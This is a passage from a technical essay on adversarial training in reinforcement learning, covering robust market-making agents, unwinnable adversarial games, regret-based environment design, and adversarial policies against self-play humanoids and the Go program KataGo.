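which is zero when δ₊ = 1/k − b. The same steps for the ask give δ₋ = 1/k + b. Spooner and Savani print both results with the sign of b reversed, which doesn't follow from their payoff. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, give the sign derived here.

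If the agent holds shares, the adversary makes b negative. The agent's best response is to lower its bid and ask by the same amount, which tends to reduce its inventory. An agent that looks one step ahead shifts its quotes by only 0.025. An agent that plans further shifts them more, because it counts the losses on a share over all the steps it may have to hold that share.

If the agent lowers both quotes by 0.13 in the fixed market, it sells about one more share than it buys every ten steps, and its income from the spread falls by only 2 per cent. Half that shift reduces inventory about half as fast but lowers income by only 0.5 per cent, because income changes little near its maximum. On the ledge, by contrast, retreating to the path reduced the robot's return by 41 per cent at the nominal odds.

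### What the trained agents did

Spooner and Savani trained each agent for a million episodes, then tested it in the fixed market for 100,000. The agents in the table were rewarded only for increases in wealth, with no penalty for risk or inventory. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Training market | Final wealth | Final inventory | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 67.0 ± 12.0 | 0.56 ± 7.55 | 1.42 |
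| Random b, A and k | 66.7 ± 11.8 | 0.38 ± 7.14 | 1.36 |
| Adversary sets b | 65.5 ± 6.9 | 0.04 ± 2.14 | 1.43 |
| Adversary sets A | 66.9 ± 13.1 | 2.45 ± 7.76 | 1.46 |
| Adversary sets k | 66.9 ± 12.7 | 0.52 ± 7.92 | 1.45 |
| Adversary sets all three | 65.1 ± 6.7 | −0.05 ± 1.94 | 1.44 |

The drift adversary learned the strategy the formula predicts, pushing the price as hard as it could against whatever the agent held. The agent trained against it ended with far less inventory, long or short, than the agent trained in the fixed market. Its average wealth was 2 per cent lower, and the standard deviation of its wealth was 43 per cent lower. Its spread hardly changed, so it didn't protect itself by trading less.

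The agent learned almost nothing about inventory from random drift. In random training, the drift was constant within each episode, equally likely to be up or down, and hidden from the agent, so holding shares cost nothing on average. But the adversary made the drift depend on the inventory, so any inventory lost money.

A penalty on inventory can produce nearly the same trade-off without an adversary. In the fixed market, an agent penalized at every step by 0.001 times the square of its inventory earned 66.1 ± 7.4 and finished with an inventory of 0.15 ± 2.97. The designer has to choose the size of the penalty, or the range of drifts if using an adversary. The range may be easier to choose, because past prices give some idea of it.

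### Why an adversary that reduces trade has no such effect

When the adversary controls only A or only k, there is no drift, and the payoff is λ₊δ₊ + λ₋δ₋, which doesn't include inventory. The adversary does best by choosing the lowest A or the highest k whatever the agent holds, so an empty inventory gives no protection.

The agent could eliminate this adversary's leverage by quoting so far from the current price that nobody trades, but it would then earn nothing. With the best quotes for the fixed market, the agent earns about 86 over 200 steps at the highest A and 51 at the lowest, so the adversary's leverage is about 34. A worst-case agent maximises its lowest possible return rather than minimising the adversary's leverage, so it would choose these quotes over not trading.

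The order arrival rate, A, doesn't affect the best quotes because it doesn't appear in 1/k. A higher k should make the agent quote closer to the current price, with a spread of 1.07 at the top of the range. But the agent trained against the k adversary kept a spread of 1.45, so the one-step formula doesn't explain everything these agents learned.

Spooner and Savani conclude that an adversary leads to useful risk aversion only if it controls something linked to a source of variation in the agent's wealth, such as inventory. A replication by Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2023), *Robust Market Making*, only partly supports this conclusion. It used a different learning algorithm and trained the adversary first, then the agent. The agent trained in the fixed market earned 66.77 ± 11.26. Agents trained against an adversary earned 61.10 ± 4.07 when it controlled drift, 54.57 ± 4.09 when it controlled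 A, and 54.55 ± 4.07 when it controlled k.

All three adversaries therefore reduced the variation in wealth by about the same amount, as did random training. The payoff doesn't explain this for A and k, and the 2023 results don't include inventories, which might. The training procedure itself may have had an effect. The drift adversary still gave the best result of the three, since its agent lost only 8 per cent of its earnings instead of 18.

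### Penalties and the avoidance of trade

Spooner and Savani also combined the adversary with explicit penalties on inventory. With one exception, these agents earned less per unit of variation than the agent trained against the full adversary without a penalty. Spooner and Savani suggest that penalties may give the adversary more power and lead to strategies that try to avoid all trading, which they describe as a frequent problem in market making.

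Their own figures give this suggestion little support. The strongest penalty on final inventory raised the spread from 1.44 to 1.75, which would reduce trades by about a fifth if the quotes are symmetrical. But an agent trained with the same penalty in the fixed market had a spread of 1.76, so the penalty alone can explain the wider quotes. The agent with both the penalty and the adversary still traded enough to earn 60.5.

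### Declining to quote

Spooner and Savani's agent has to quote at every step. Wang and colleagues ask why a market maker should keep bidding for an asset when its price is falling and the market maker already holds a lot of it. Real exchanges let market makers stop quoting some of the time. The London Stock Exchange requires registered market makers to quote for at least 90 per cent of continuous trading in the mandatory period, and Deutsche Börse requires 50 per cent of daily trading hours on a monthly average.

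In the 2023 experiments, Wang and colleagues trained an agent that always quotes, then trained a second agent to decide at every step whether to use the first agent's quotes. One version of the second agent could quote both prices or neither, and another could also quote only the bid or only the ask.

The agents hardly used these options. The version with four choices quoted both prices in at least 96 per cent of steps in every test, and in some cases 99.9 per cent or more. It declined to quote either price in at most 0.09 per cent of steps. When trained against the full adversary without a penalty, it earned 57.61 ± 3.46, compared with 57.74 ± 3.49 for the agent that always quoted, so being able to refuse made almost no difference to earnings.

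Wang and colleagues suggest that the quotes already controlled the risk, and that each trade was too small to be dangerous because the agent could buy or sell only one share at a time. To make the first point exact, suppose that one more share would cost the agent c in future losses. The agent then maximises A e^(−kδ₊)(δ₊ − c), and its best bid is 1/k + c below the current price. Each purchase at that price brings a profit of 1/k after future losses, while refusing to quote brings nothing, so an agent that can set its own prices never needs to refuse.

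But the agent can come very close to refusing to trade. If c is 3, the best bid in the fixed market is 3.67 below the current price, where the agent would buy about one share every 350 steps. An exchange would still count this agent as quoting all the time, so the quoting ratio doesn't show whether an agent is willing to trade. We also have to look at its spread or its earnings.

Refusing to trade becomes more attractive when the agent can't adjust its prices. In *Market Making with Model Uncertainty* (2015), a market maker decides which of several outstanding orders to accept. The orders are for securities that pay out only if a particular event happens, so a buyer's worst case is normally a loss. In simulations with five levels of aversion to uncertainty, from 0 to 2, the market maker accepted no orders at levels above 0.4, since its worst case was a loss if it traded and zero if it refused.

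A follow-up experiment in *ARL-Based Multi-Action Market Making with Hawkes Processes and Variable Volatility* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2024) also produced agents that often refused to quote a buying price, a selling price or both. In its market, each trade briefly makes further trades more likely. Some agents were trained with a price volatility of 2 and others with 200. Those trained at 2 quoted both prices at least about 92 per cent of the time. Those trained at 200 often quoted only one, and a few often quoted neither.

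In the most extreme case, an agent trained at a volatility of 200, with a penalty on final inventory and no learned adversary, quoted neither price in 45 per cent of steps. It earned 1.21 ± 1.63, compared with 2.36 ± 2.95 for an agent trained the same way at a volatility of 2. An agent trained against the full adversary, with the same penalty and volatility, quoted both prices at every step and earned 2.64, so the adversary didn't cause the refusals to quote.

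Wang and colleagues point out that the agents trained at 200 had to use quotes learned at a volatility of 2. These agents couldn't make their prices safer, so they could protect themselves only by quoting less.

The volatility figures are doubtful. At a volatility of 200, the price would move by about 14 in a typical step, and holding a single share would make wealth vary far more than the reported 1.63 or 2.95. One passage in the 2024 work gives the final test volatility as 2, which would fit the reported variation in wealth better. The results are therefore weak evidence about how the agents would behave in a volatile market.

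### Clustered orders and price impact

In 2026, Yang and Xu added clustered orders and price impact to the game. Price impact means that the agent's own trades move the price, which falls by ξ when the agent buys a share and rises by ξ when it sells one. In their formula, the best bid and the best ask each move ξ further from the current price.

The formula leaves out the effect on shares the agent already holds. An agent that holds ten shares and buys another loses ξ on all eleven. Price impact therefore gives the agent a second reason to avoid a large inventory, even without drift.

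Yang and Xu compared four ways of training an agent: in a fixed market, in random markets, against an adversary that sets b, A and k, and against one that also controls clustering and price impact. The last agent also had a network that could remember the order of recent events. They tested all four agents in 19 markets and compared their average wealth in the worst 10 per cent of episodes.

By this measure, the older adversarial method beat random training in 9 markets and trailed it in 10. Yang and Xu sort most of the 10 into three groups: markets with strongly clustered orders, markets that combine strong drift with frequent trades, and markets where the supply of orders matters most. They say the method trailed because its adversary concentrates on a few bad markets, while random training covers the possibilities more evenly.

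The results show a simpler pattern when grouped by the direction of the drift. The older adversarial method won in all six markets with rising prices and lost in all five with falling prices. In the eight markets without drift, it won in the three with price impact and lost in the other five. The final inventories may explain why drift matters so much. The table gives average wealth in three markets that differ only in their drift, and average final inventory in the one without drift.

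| Training | Price rises | No drift | Price falls | Final inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed market | 9.8 | 15.0 | 20.1 | −1.29 |
| Random markets | 15.3 | 20.9 | 27.3 | −1.48 |
| Older adversarial method | 17.6 | 19.8 | 22.2 | −0.54 |
| New adversarial method | 27.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | −0.15 |

The agent from random training tended to owe shares, so it gained when the price fell and lost when it rose. Its wealth differed by 12.0 between falling and rising markets, compared with 4.6 for the older adversarial method and 0.9 for the new one. Since the total drift differed by 10, the payoff formula implies average inventories of about −1.2, −0.5 and −0.1 respectively, close to the measured final inventories. Drift therefore had less effect on the adversarially trained agents, and random training did better in falling markets at least partly because its agent was in effect betting on a fall.

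The adversary in this version of the older method was weaker than Spooner and Savani's because it chose the market once per episode, whereas theirs could change the drift at every step in response to the agent's inventory. An adversary that chooses once can punish an agent for usually owing shares, but not for random swings in either direction. Consistent with this, adversarial training moved the average inventory closer to zero but left the standard deviation at about 0.75.

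The new method beat the older one in all 19 markets and random training in 18. The exception was a market with falling prices, where it helps to owe shares. The new agent also had the memory network, so these results don't show that a stronger adversary produces better retreat.

All four agents may also have been poor traders. The market without drift in the table has the same settings as Spooner and Savani's fixed market. Every agent in Spooner and Savani's table earned at least 65 in that market, while Yang and Xu's best agent earned 27. Some of the differences between Yang and Xu's methods may come from how well each agent had learned to trade, not from how it handled risk.

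### Standing still without an adversary

An agent with no adversary can also stop acting. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) studied agents that maximise reward while keeping the expected cost of failures below a limit. In one task, a simulated robot hand with 24 controllable joint movements has to turn a pen to a target position, and dropping the pen is a failure with a cost of 1. A limit of 0.01 therefore allows about one drop in a hundred attempts.

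As Mani and colleagues lowered the limit, the hand dropped the pen less often during training but also did the task worse. At a limit of 0.01, it learned nothing about the task and stopped moving. An observer could easily mistake this stillness for retreat from an adversary, since a still hand is unlikely to drop anything.

The researchers attribute the behaviour to early experience. An agent fails often at first, and heavy penalties for these failures can discourage it from exploring before it has found a safe way to do the task. They demonstrated this with a second agent, which had to cross a small island on a grid without stepping into the water. It learned to move back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. Its value estimates were low everywhere, so it had not learned to tell dangerous squares from safe ones.

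Mani and colleagues then also gave the island agent its distance from the nearest water. With this information, it explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal. The grid had no random disturbances, so a safe route had always been available, and standing still was never the best policy, even for an agent that put great weight on safety.

### Telling useful retreat from giving up

Neither low leverage nor a low failure rate can distinguish the two, because an agent that does nothing scores well on both. A better test compares how much reward the agent gives up with how much risk it avoids. The table compares cautious market makers with less cautious ones tested in the same market.

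| Cautious agent | Compared with | Change in average wealth | Change in standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against the drift adversary | Trained in the fixed market | −2% | −43% |
| Small inventory penalty, fixed market | No penalty, fixed market | −1% | −38% |
| Quotes neither price in 45% of steps | Almost always quotes both | −49% | −45% |

The first two agents gave up very little income to avoid a large part of the risk, so they had found a better way of doing the same job. The third agent's income fell by about the same proportion as its risk, as if it had halved the size of its business. Switching off a good market maker half the time would have the same effect, so the agent had found no skilful way to avoid risk, though some owners may still prefer a smaller and safer business.

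We still can't tell from this comparison why an agent has stopped. Standing still can be the correct answer to the problem the designer set. If every active policy does worse in its worst case than doing nothing, as for the market maker that refused all orders, more training won't help, and the designer has to change the uncertainty set or the reward. If a better policy exists but the agent hasn't found it, the problem is in the training, and the designer can try starting with an easier task, showing the agent a successful example, or giving it better information about the danger, as on the island.

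The robot hand is harder to judge, because nobody has shown that it could turn the pen while dropping it only once in a hundred attempts. Mani and colleagues' remedy trains a network to estimate how many steps away a failure is and gives that estimate to the agent. At the looser limit of 0.1, the remedy raised the average return from 4,154 to 7,176 and reduced drops during training from 6,667 to 4,797. At that limit, at least, the original agent had been giving up reward without becoming any safer.

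## When the adversary cannot be beaten

An adversary can be so strong that no policy succeeds. This may have happened with Tessler and colleagues' takeover adversary on InvertedPendulum, whereas the robot hand may have had a better policy than staying still.

### A game that every policy loses

The safe path guarantees the robot a reward of 10 whatever the adversary does. But if the adversary can also start a landslide that sweeps the robot off either route before it collects any reward, the worst case is 0 for the ledge, the path and any mixture of the two. Every policy is then optimal for the worst-case problem, including policies that would do very badly without a landslide.

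*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) gives the example of a car whose adversary can choose an extreme snowstorm and a high starting speed. The car then loses its grip whatever it does. If it trains only on such runs, it never learns to drive in good weather either.

Algorithms such as PPO make an action more likely when it leads to a higher return than predicted, and less likely when the return is lower. If every run returns 0 and the predicted return is also 0, the updates don't push the policy in any particular direction. The agent's behaviour then depends on its random starting parameters, what it learned before the adversary became too strong, and minor terms in the reward. For example, if the reward includes a small penalty for movement, the agent will learn to stand still, and an observer may think it is overcautious.

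Training several agents from different starting parameters may help distinguish overcautious agents from agents in an unwinnable game. Overcautious agents should all behave similarly, because caution earns more reward in their game, whereas agents in an unwinnable game should differ from one another unless something like a penalty for using energy favours one behaviour.

The learning signal also disappears when the game is winnable but the agent is not yet skilled enough to have won, so the returns alone don't show whether a task is impossible or just very hard.

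### An adversary that builds mazes

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) studied an adversary that designs whole environments. On a 13-by-13 grid, it places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks. The agent sees only a 5-by-5 patch and has to find the goal before time runs out.

An adversary rewarded only when the agent fails does best if the agent never reaches the goal. The surest way is to wall the goal off, so that the agent cannot reach it whatever it learns.

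Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, counted the impossible mazes in a similar experiment, in which a mouse looks for cheese. Their adversary stored the mazes where the agent scored worst. In most training set-ups, about 80 per cent of the stored mazes were impossible, compared with about 18 per cent of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in a corner. The trained agents did badly in every kind of maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the agents received no reward in the stored mazes and so had nothing to learn from.

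### Paying the adversary for regret

Dennis and colleagues' solution, PAIRED, adds a second solver called the antagonist, which attempts the same mazes as the agent. The adversary's reward is the gap between the two solvers' returns. This gap estimates regret in the usual sense, not in Belaire and colleagues' sense. Training goes as follows:

1. The adversary builds a maze.
2. The agent and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
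3. The regret estimate is the antagonist's best return minus the agent's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, and the agent receives its negative. (In some runs, both solvers learned from the ordinary maze reward instead.)
5. All three networks update, and the process returns to step 1.

An agent earns 1 − 0.9M/250 if it reaches the goal in M steps, where 250 is the step limit, and 0 if it fails. Suppose the adversary can choose between a maze with a walled-off goal and a maze with a 50-step route to the goal. The antagonist solves the second maze in 50 steps, while the agent does so in half its attempts.

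| Maze | Antagonist's best return | Agent's average return | Adversary's reward for failure | Adversary's reward for regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50-step route | 0.82 | 0.41 | −0.41 | 0.41 |

Rewarding the adversary for regret instead of for the agent's failure leads it to build solvable mazes rather than impossible ones. Regret also favours easy mazes that the agent still fails. If the agent always fails and the antagonist always succeeds, the adversary's reward is 0.96 for a 10-step maze but only 0.82 for a 50-step maze. Once the agent has learned to solve the short maze, the adversary has to find a harder one.

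A minimax regret policy makes its largest regret as small as possible. Dennis and colleagues compare it with worst-case planning in a small example. Policy A scores 0 in both of two environments, while policy B scores 100 in one and −1 in the other. A worst-case planner chooses A, giving up a possible 100 to avoid losing 1. If we change the −1 to 0, the two policies tie under worst-case planning. The largest regret is 100 for A and at most 1 for B, so a minimax regret planner chooses B in both versions.

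They also prove that every minimax regret policy must succeed wherever success is possible, provided two conditions hold. First, some policy succeeds on every solvable task. Second, the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of returns within either group. The regret of that policy is then always smaller than the gap, whereas failing a solvable task causes a regret at least as large as the gap. The maze reward doesn't meet the second condition, because successes earn anywhere from 0.1 to nearly 1 while failures earn 0, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the maze experiments.

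### What the maze solvers learned

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with an adversary rewarded when the agent failed and with random placement of the blocks. Random mazes did not become more difficult during training. Agents trained against the adversary rewarded for failure learned to solve mazes only about as long as those solved by agents trained on random mazes. PAIRED's adversary began with few blocks and short routes and gradually added more blocks, until its agents solved mazes with an average shortest route of about 15 steps.

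They then tested the agents on mazes designed by a person, which none of the agents had seen. The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent reached the goal.

| Test | Random mazes | Adversary paid for failure | PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Maze | 0% | 0% | 18% |

Each figure comes from 50 attempts, ten by each of five trained agents, so the percentages are rough. Agents trained with PAIRED clearly learned more than those trained with the other methods, but they still failed most of the time.

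In another experiment, the adversary twisted Hopper's joints. Its maximum force rose from 10% to 100% of the agent's own over 300 rounds of training. At 100%, an adversary rewarded when the agent failed drove the agent's reward to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary also lowered the reward but left the task possible, and its agent coped better with new masses and friction levels. A cap on the force, as in RARL, avoids the problem only if the designer knows roughly how much the agent can withstand.

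### When both solvers fail

PAIRED can lose its learning signal too. In an alternative design, the adversary chose the contents of each of the maze's 169 squares in turn, and the average solved route was only about 2 steps long. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained adversary in this design builds mostly impossible mazes. Both solvers then score zero, so the adversary gets no signal about which changes would make a maze useful.

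Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) met the same problem with websites in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*. Their adversary assembled pages from 40 ready-made parts, such as text boxes and menus, and the agents had to follow instructions, for example to book a flight. On a shopping page with dozens of buttons and only one correct choice, two untrained agents click wrongly and collect similar small penalties, so the regret is close to zero. The original PAIRED failed to learn.

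Gur and colleagues stopped assigning fixed roles to the solvers and defined regret as half the gap between their two scores. Regret defined this way can never be negative, but it is still zero when both solvers score the same. The researchers therefore also trained the adversary to use fewer parts when the better solver was doing badly and more when it was doing well. Agents trained with both changes completed more than 80 per cent of tasks at the easiest of four difficulty levels, on websites they had not seen in training.

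Flexible roles don't help everywhere. When Dennis and colleagues had earlier tried them in their maze experiments, the mazes were simpler and results on the test mazes were worse than with the original method. The limit on difficulty addresses the problem more directly, because it lets the adversary return to easy tasks when the regret estimate is uninformative.

### When regret cannot fall any further

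Even with a perfect measure of regret, training can focus on environments where the agent can't reduce its regret. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) call this problem regret stagnation in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. In their main example, the agent must choose which way to turn at a T-junction. The reward is 1 at one end and -1 at the other, but the agent can't see which is which. Its best policy against an adversary is to turn at random, for an average reward of 0. An agent that knew which way to turn would get 1, so the regret is 1, and no training can reduce it.

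The adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, which give a reward of at most 0.9. An agent that never solves one has a regret of at most 0.9 there, so the adversary keeps choosing T-junctions. If both guess at the T-junctions, an agent that solves every ordinary maze and one that solves none have the same maximum regret, 1. They are therefore equally good by minimax regret, just as the ledge and the path under the landslide were equally good by worst-case planning.

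Beukman and colleagues also tested a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. Pulling the correct lever earns 1 and pulling any other loses 1. The adversary can hide which lever is correct, and both amounts are then ten times larger. A random guess at a hidden lever earns −9.7 on average, a regret of 19.7, while regret can't exceed 2 when the correct lever is visible. The minimax regret agent trained almost entirely on hidden levers, learned to guess, and then failed even when it could see the correct lever.

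The remedy, ReMiDi, plays the regret game in stages. When the agent can't reduce its regret further, ReMiDi freezes the agent's behaviour in every situation that could arise in the tasks the adversary has been choosing. It then removes those tasks and starts a new game with the rest. In the lever example, the agent first learns to guess, then learns to pull the correct lever when it can see which one is correct.

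The largest experiment used four simulated bodies. In some tasks the agent had to walk while the adversary distorted its movements, and in others it had to guess a hidden action for a large reward or penalty. The table gives the average return for undisturbed walking after training.

| Body | Adversary paid for failure | Minimax regret | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −49 | −50 | 257 |
| HalfCheetah | −16 | −19 | 321 |
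| Hopper | 86 | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 148 | 126 | 344 |

Minimax regret did no better here than training on failure, because both adversaries mostly chose the guessing tasks. But Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to produce stagnation, which they note had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. Stagnation can't occur if one policy does well at every task, and errors in the usual regret estimates also make it less likely. ReMiDi also requires knowing which situations can occur in which tasks, and this is often impractical outside small simulations.

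### Scoring tasks by what the agent can learn

Much recent work replaces regret with learnability. If the agent solves a task with probability p, its learnability is p(1 − p), which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) chooses tasks by learnability, citing Rutherford and colleagues' finding that two common regret estimates correlate poorly with it. The table applies the definitions to four kinds of task.

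| Task | True regret | PAIRED's estimate | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Already mastered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, but neither solver has succeeded | High | 0 | 0 |
| T-junction, guessing at random | 1 | About 1 | 0.25, the maximum |

Choosing tasks by learnability avoids impossible ones, but the agent still stagnates at the T-junction, where it succeeds half the time and can't improve. Learnability also gives a score of zero to a hard task that the agent has yet to solve, a flaw that So and colleagues point out in both PAIRED and learnability.

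In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) used mazes in which the agent sometimes has to fetch a key to unlock a door. Few random mazes require the key, and choosing mazes by learnability worked poorly. The two common regret estimates also favour mazes that the agent already solves often, because one gives higher scores when runs go better than expected and the other needs at least one very successful run. Mead and colleagues instead score a maze by how far the agent's estimate of its prospects falls during a run. Since the agent may overestimate its prospects in an impossible maze, they set the score to zero if it has never solved the maze, so the method again overlooks hard mazes that the agent has yet to solve.

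Another adversary builds each part of the maze just before the agent sees it, so the adversary learns sooner which parts caused trouble. It did best in the key mazes, and its advantage grew when the training mazes were larger. But training took about four times as long.

A poor regret estimate can be worse than none. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared exact regret with an estimate based on the agent's best past return. In a task with keys and chests, an adversary that could edit its mazes did worse than random training when it used the estimate, but did well when it used exact regret. The agent was unlikely to get a high return by chance in the mazes that mattered most, so the estimate made those mazes look unimportant.

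*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, by Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), addresses a different weakness, which is that PAIRED's training isn't guaranteed to converge. Their adversary adjusts the probabilities of tasks on a fixed list and earns a bonus for spreading the probability across tasks. They prove that training converges when the adversary's score is regret or the agent's negative return. Their method beat earlier ones in two of three environments, though the practical version drops some of the proof's assumptions. In an unwinnable game, however, training can converge to any of the losing policies, so convergence doesn't make the game useful.

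So and colleagues try to learn which starting conditions are winnable. In a simulation without random events, one safe run proves that a condition is winnable, but a crash doesn't prove it unwinnable, because a better policy might have avoided the crash. They therefore train a classifier that gives more weight to successes. They then train the agent partly on conditions it has survived before but now handles badly, and partly on conditions the classifier still labels unwinnable, in case the agent has become good enough to survive them.

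In Hopper, the agent soon learned to stay safe on flat ground, and the method then used a third of its runs to train on a small gap between two platforms. The agent eventually learned to recover there, while one trained with an older method kept falling. Across their tasks, So and colleagues report over 50 per cent more coverage of the difficult conditions than the best existing method. RARL came second on difficult conditions in three of five tasks, but it also failed more often than any other method in conditions that agents trained on random conditions could handle. The new method requires a deterministic environment, because a single safe run in a random one could be due to luck.

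## Learning the habits of one opponent

A robot that trains against one learned adversary meets only that adversary's disturbances, so it can earn a high return without learning to handle any others. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, give the example of a robot that has to walk east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. If the wind in a given state always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north there. It will also lean north when the air is still, and may fall over.

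### A game that goes round in circles

Suppose the robot chooses which way to lean for a whole run, and the adversary chooses the wind without seeing that choice. The table gives the robot's reward.

| | Wind from the north | Wind from the south |
|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 1 | −1 |
| Lean south | −1 | 1 |

If the two players train in turns, and each finds its best response every time, training goes as follows:

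1. The robot starts by leaning north.
2. The adversary switches to a south wind, and the robot earns −1.
3. The robot learns to lean south and earns 1.
4. The adversary switches to a north wind, and the robot earns −1.
5. The robot learns to lean north again and earns 1, which returns the game to step 1.

An adversary trained against the robot's latest policy would reduce the robot's reward to −1. The robot's final score still makes it look perfectly robust, because it earns the maximum reward at the end of each of its turns.

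If the engineers keep both old policies and toss a coin at the start of each run to choose between them, the robot earns 0 on average whatever the wind does. This is the best guarantee available in this game. Liang and colleagues' GRAD uses the same idea when it trains against mixtures of past opponents. Averaging the parameters of the two policies is different, and might produce a network that behaves like neither.

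### Opponents that win without standing up

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, often including old ones, so that it can't just learn to beat the latest version. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested how well this works, using simulated humanoids that other researchers had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. They froze each humanoid's policy and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the opponent only for winning.

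In one game, a runner has to cross a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. The blocker from self-play won 47 per cent of games. The new blocker won 86 per cent, although it never stood up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact.

Gleave and colleagues then blinded the runner by fixing its reading of the opponent's position at a typical starting value. The blinded runner won 99 per cent of games against the new opponent, so that opponent had been winning by affecting what the runner saw. But blinding the runner also raised the normal blocker's share of wins from 47 to 78 per cent. These results form a cycle like the one in the wind game. The normal blocker usually beats the blinded runner, the blinded runner beats the new opponent, and the new opponent beats the sighted runner, which is roughly even with the normal blocker.

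The runner could cope with opponents that were merely strange, since limp opponents and ones that moved at random won less than 1 per cent of these games. Training had therefore produced particular postures that the runner's network handled badly. In sumo wrestling, where a player loses by falling, the new opponent knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of games. Against two other victims, the kneeling opponents won only 62 and 45 per cent of games, less than the best normal opponents did.

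The obvious defence is to train the victim further against the opponent that beat it. When Gleave and colleagues did this with the runner, the opponent's win rate fell to about 10 per cent, but the runner lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. A second runner, trained against an opponent chosen at random from the two, lost less of this ability, though the normal blocker still won 57 per cent of their games.

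Neither runner had become robust. When Gleave and colleagues trained new opponents against them, the new opponents won at least as often as the first one had. They won in a different way, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. The extra training seems to have stopped the sight of a contorted body from disrupting the runners, but not to have protected them from a body in their way.

### Attacks on Go programs

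The humanoids were not very skilful, and a better agent might not have had their weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo plays far better than any human, but their adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against it.

A Go player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The adversary lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring itself. KataGo misjudges the danger until it is too late to save the ring. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs. Human experts can copy this "cyclic" attack and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

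KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions typical of the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. One trained a victim and an adversary in turns for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design.

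The table gives results against newly trained adversaries. "Visits" means the number of positions the program examines before each move. KataGo needs about 64 to play at a superhuman level, while the transformer needs about 32,768 to match top human players. The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Defence | New adversary | Visits | Adversary's wins |
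|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
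| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

After KataGo trained on attack positions, the original adversary never beat it again. But one new adversary found a different weakness. KataGo would give away two stones for no reason, and the rules would then stop it from recapturing. Training this "gift" adversary took only 6 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. After KataGo's developers added positions from the gift attack and a newer cyclic attack to its training, Tseng and colleagues trained another cyclic adversary that beat the updated program.

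Each victim in the nine-round defence learned to beat the adversary it trained against in more than 95 per cent of games at 256 visits. It could still beat all the earlier adversaries because its training data included games from every previous round, so the training did not go in circles as it had in the wind game. But the adversaries kept finding new versions of the cyclic attack, with rings of a different size or different stones inside them. The victims had apparently learned to defend against each version separately, although humans find them all about equally easy to defend against.

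These defences did increase the computation needed for attacks, and the separately trained adversary almost always lost when the nine-round victim searched for longer. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might protect a program completely. Finding attacks is the slow part, because training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the victims.

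More recent evidence about Go is less systematic. In 2026, KataGo's developers released stronger networks based on transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone* praises them for making fewer mistakes in complicated fights. But greater strength and a new design don't make a network robust, as Tseng and colleagues' own transformer showed. The new networks' robustness will remain uncertain until someone trains new adversaries against them.

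Ke Jie, an eight-time world Go champion, said in August 2026 that people can still beat the best programs by playing dumb. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he said the method works even if the program starts with nine extra stones. His claim fits Wang and colleagues' results, but it comes from a live stream, not a controlled test.

Exploiting a program's weakness is different from beating it by playing well, as a match in July 2026 shows. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, against KataGo, which had 20 seconds per move. He won the second game by keeping the position simple and protecting his lead, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He won the match two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). Shin needed a head start to win, whereas Ke Jie says that a person who exploits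 the weakness can give the program one.

### Training against several adversaries

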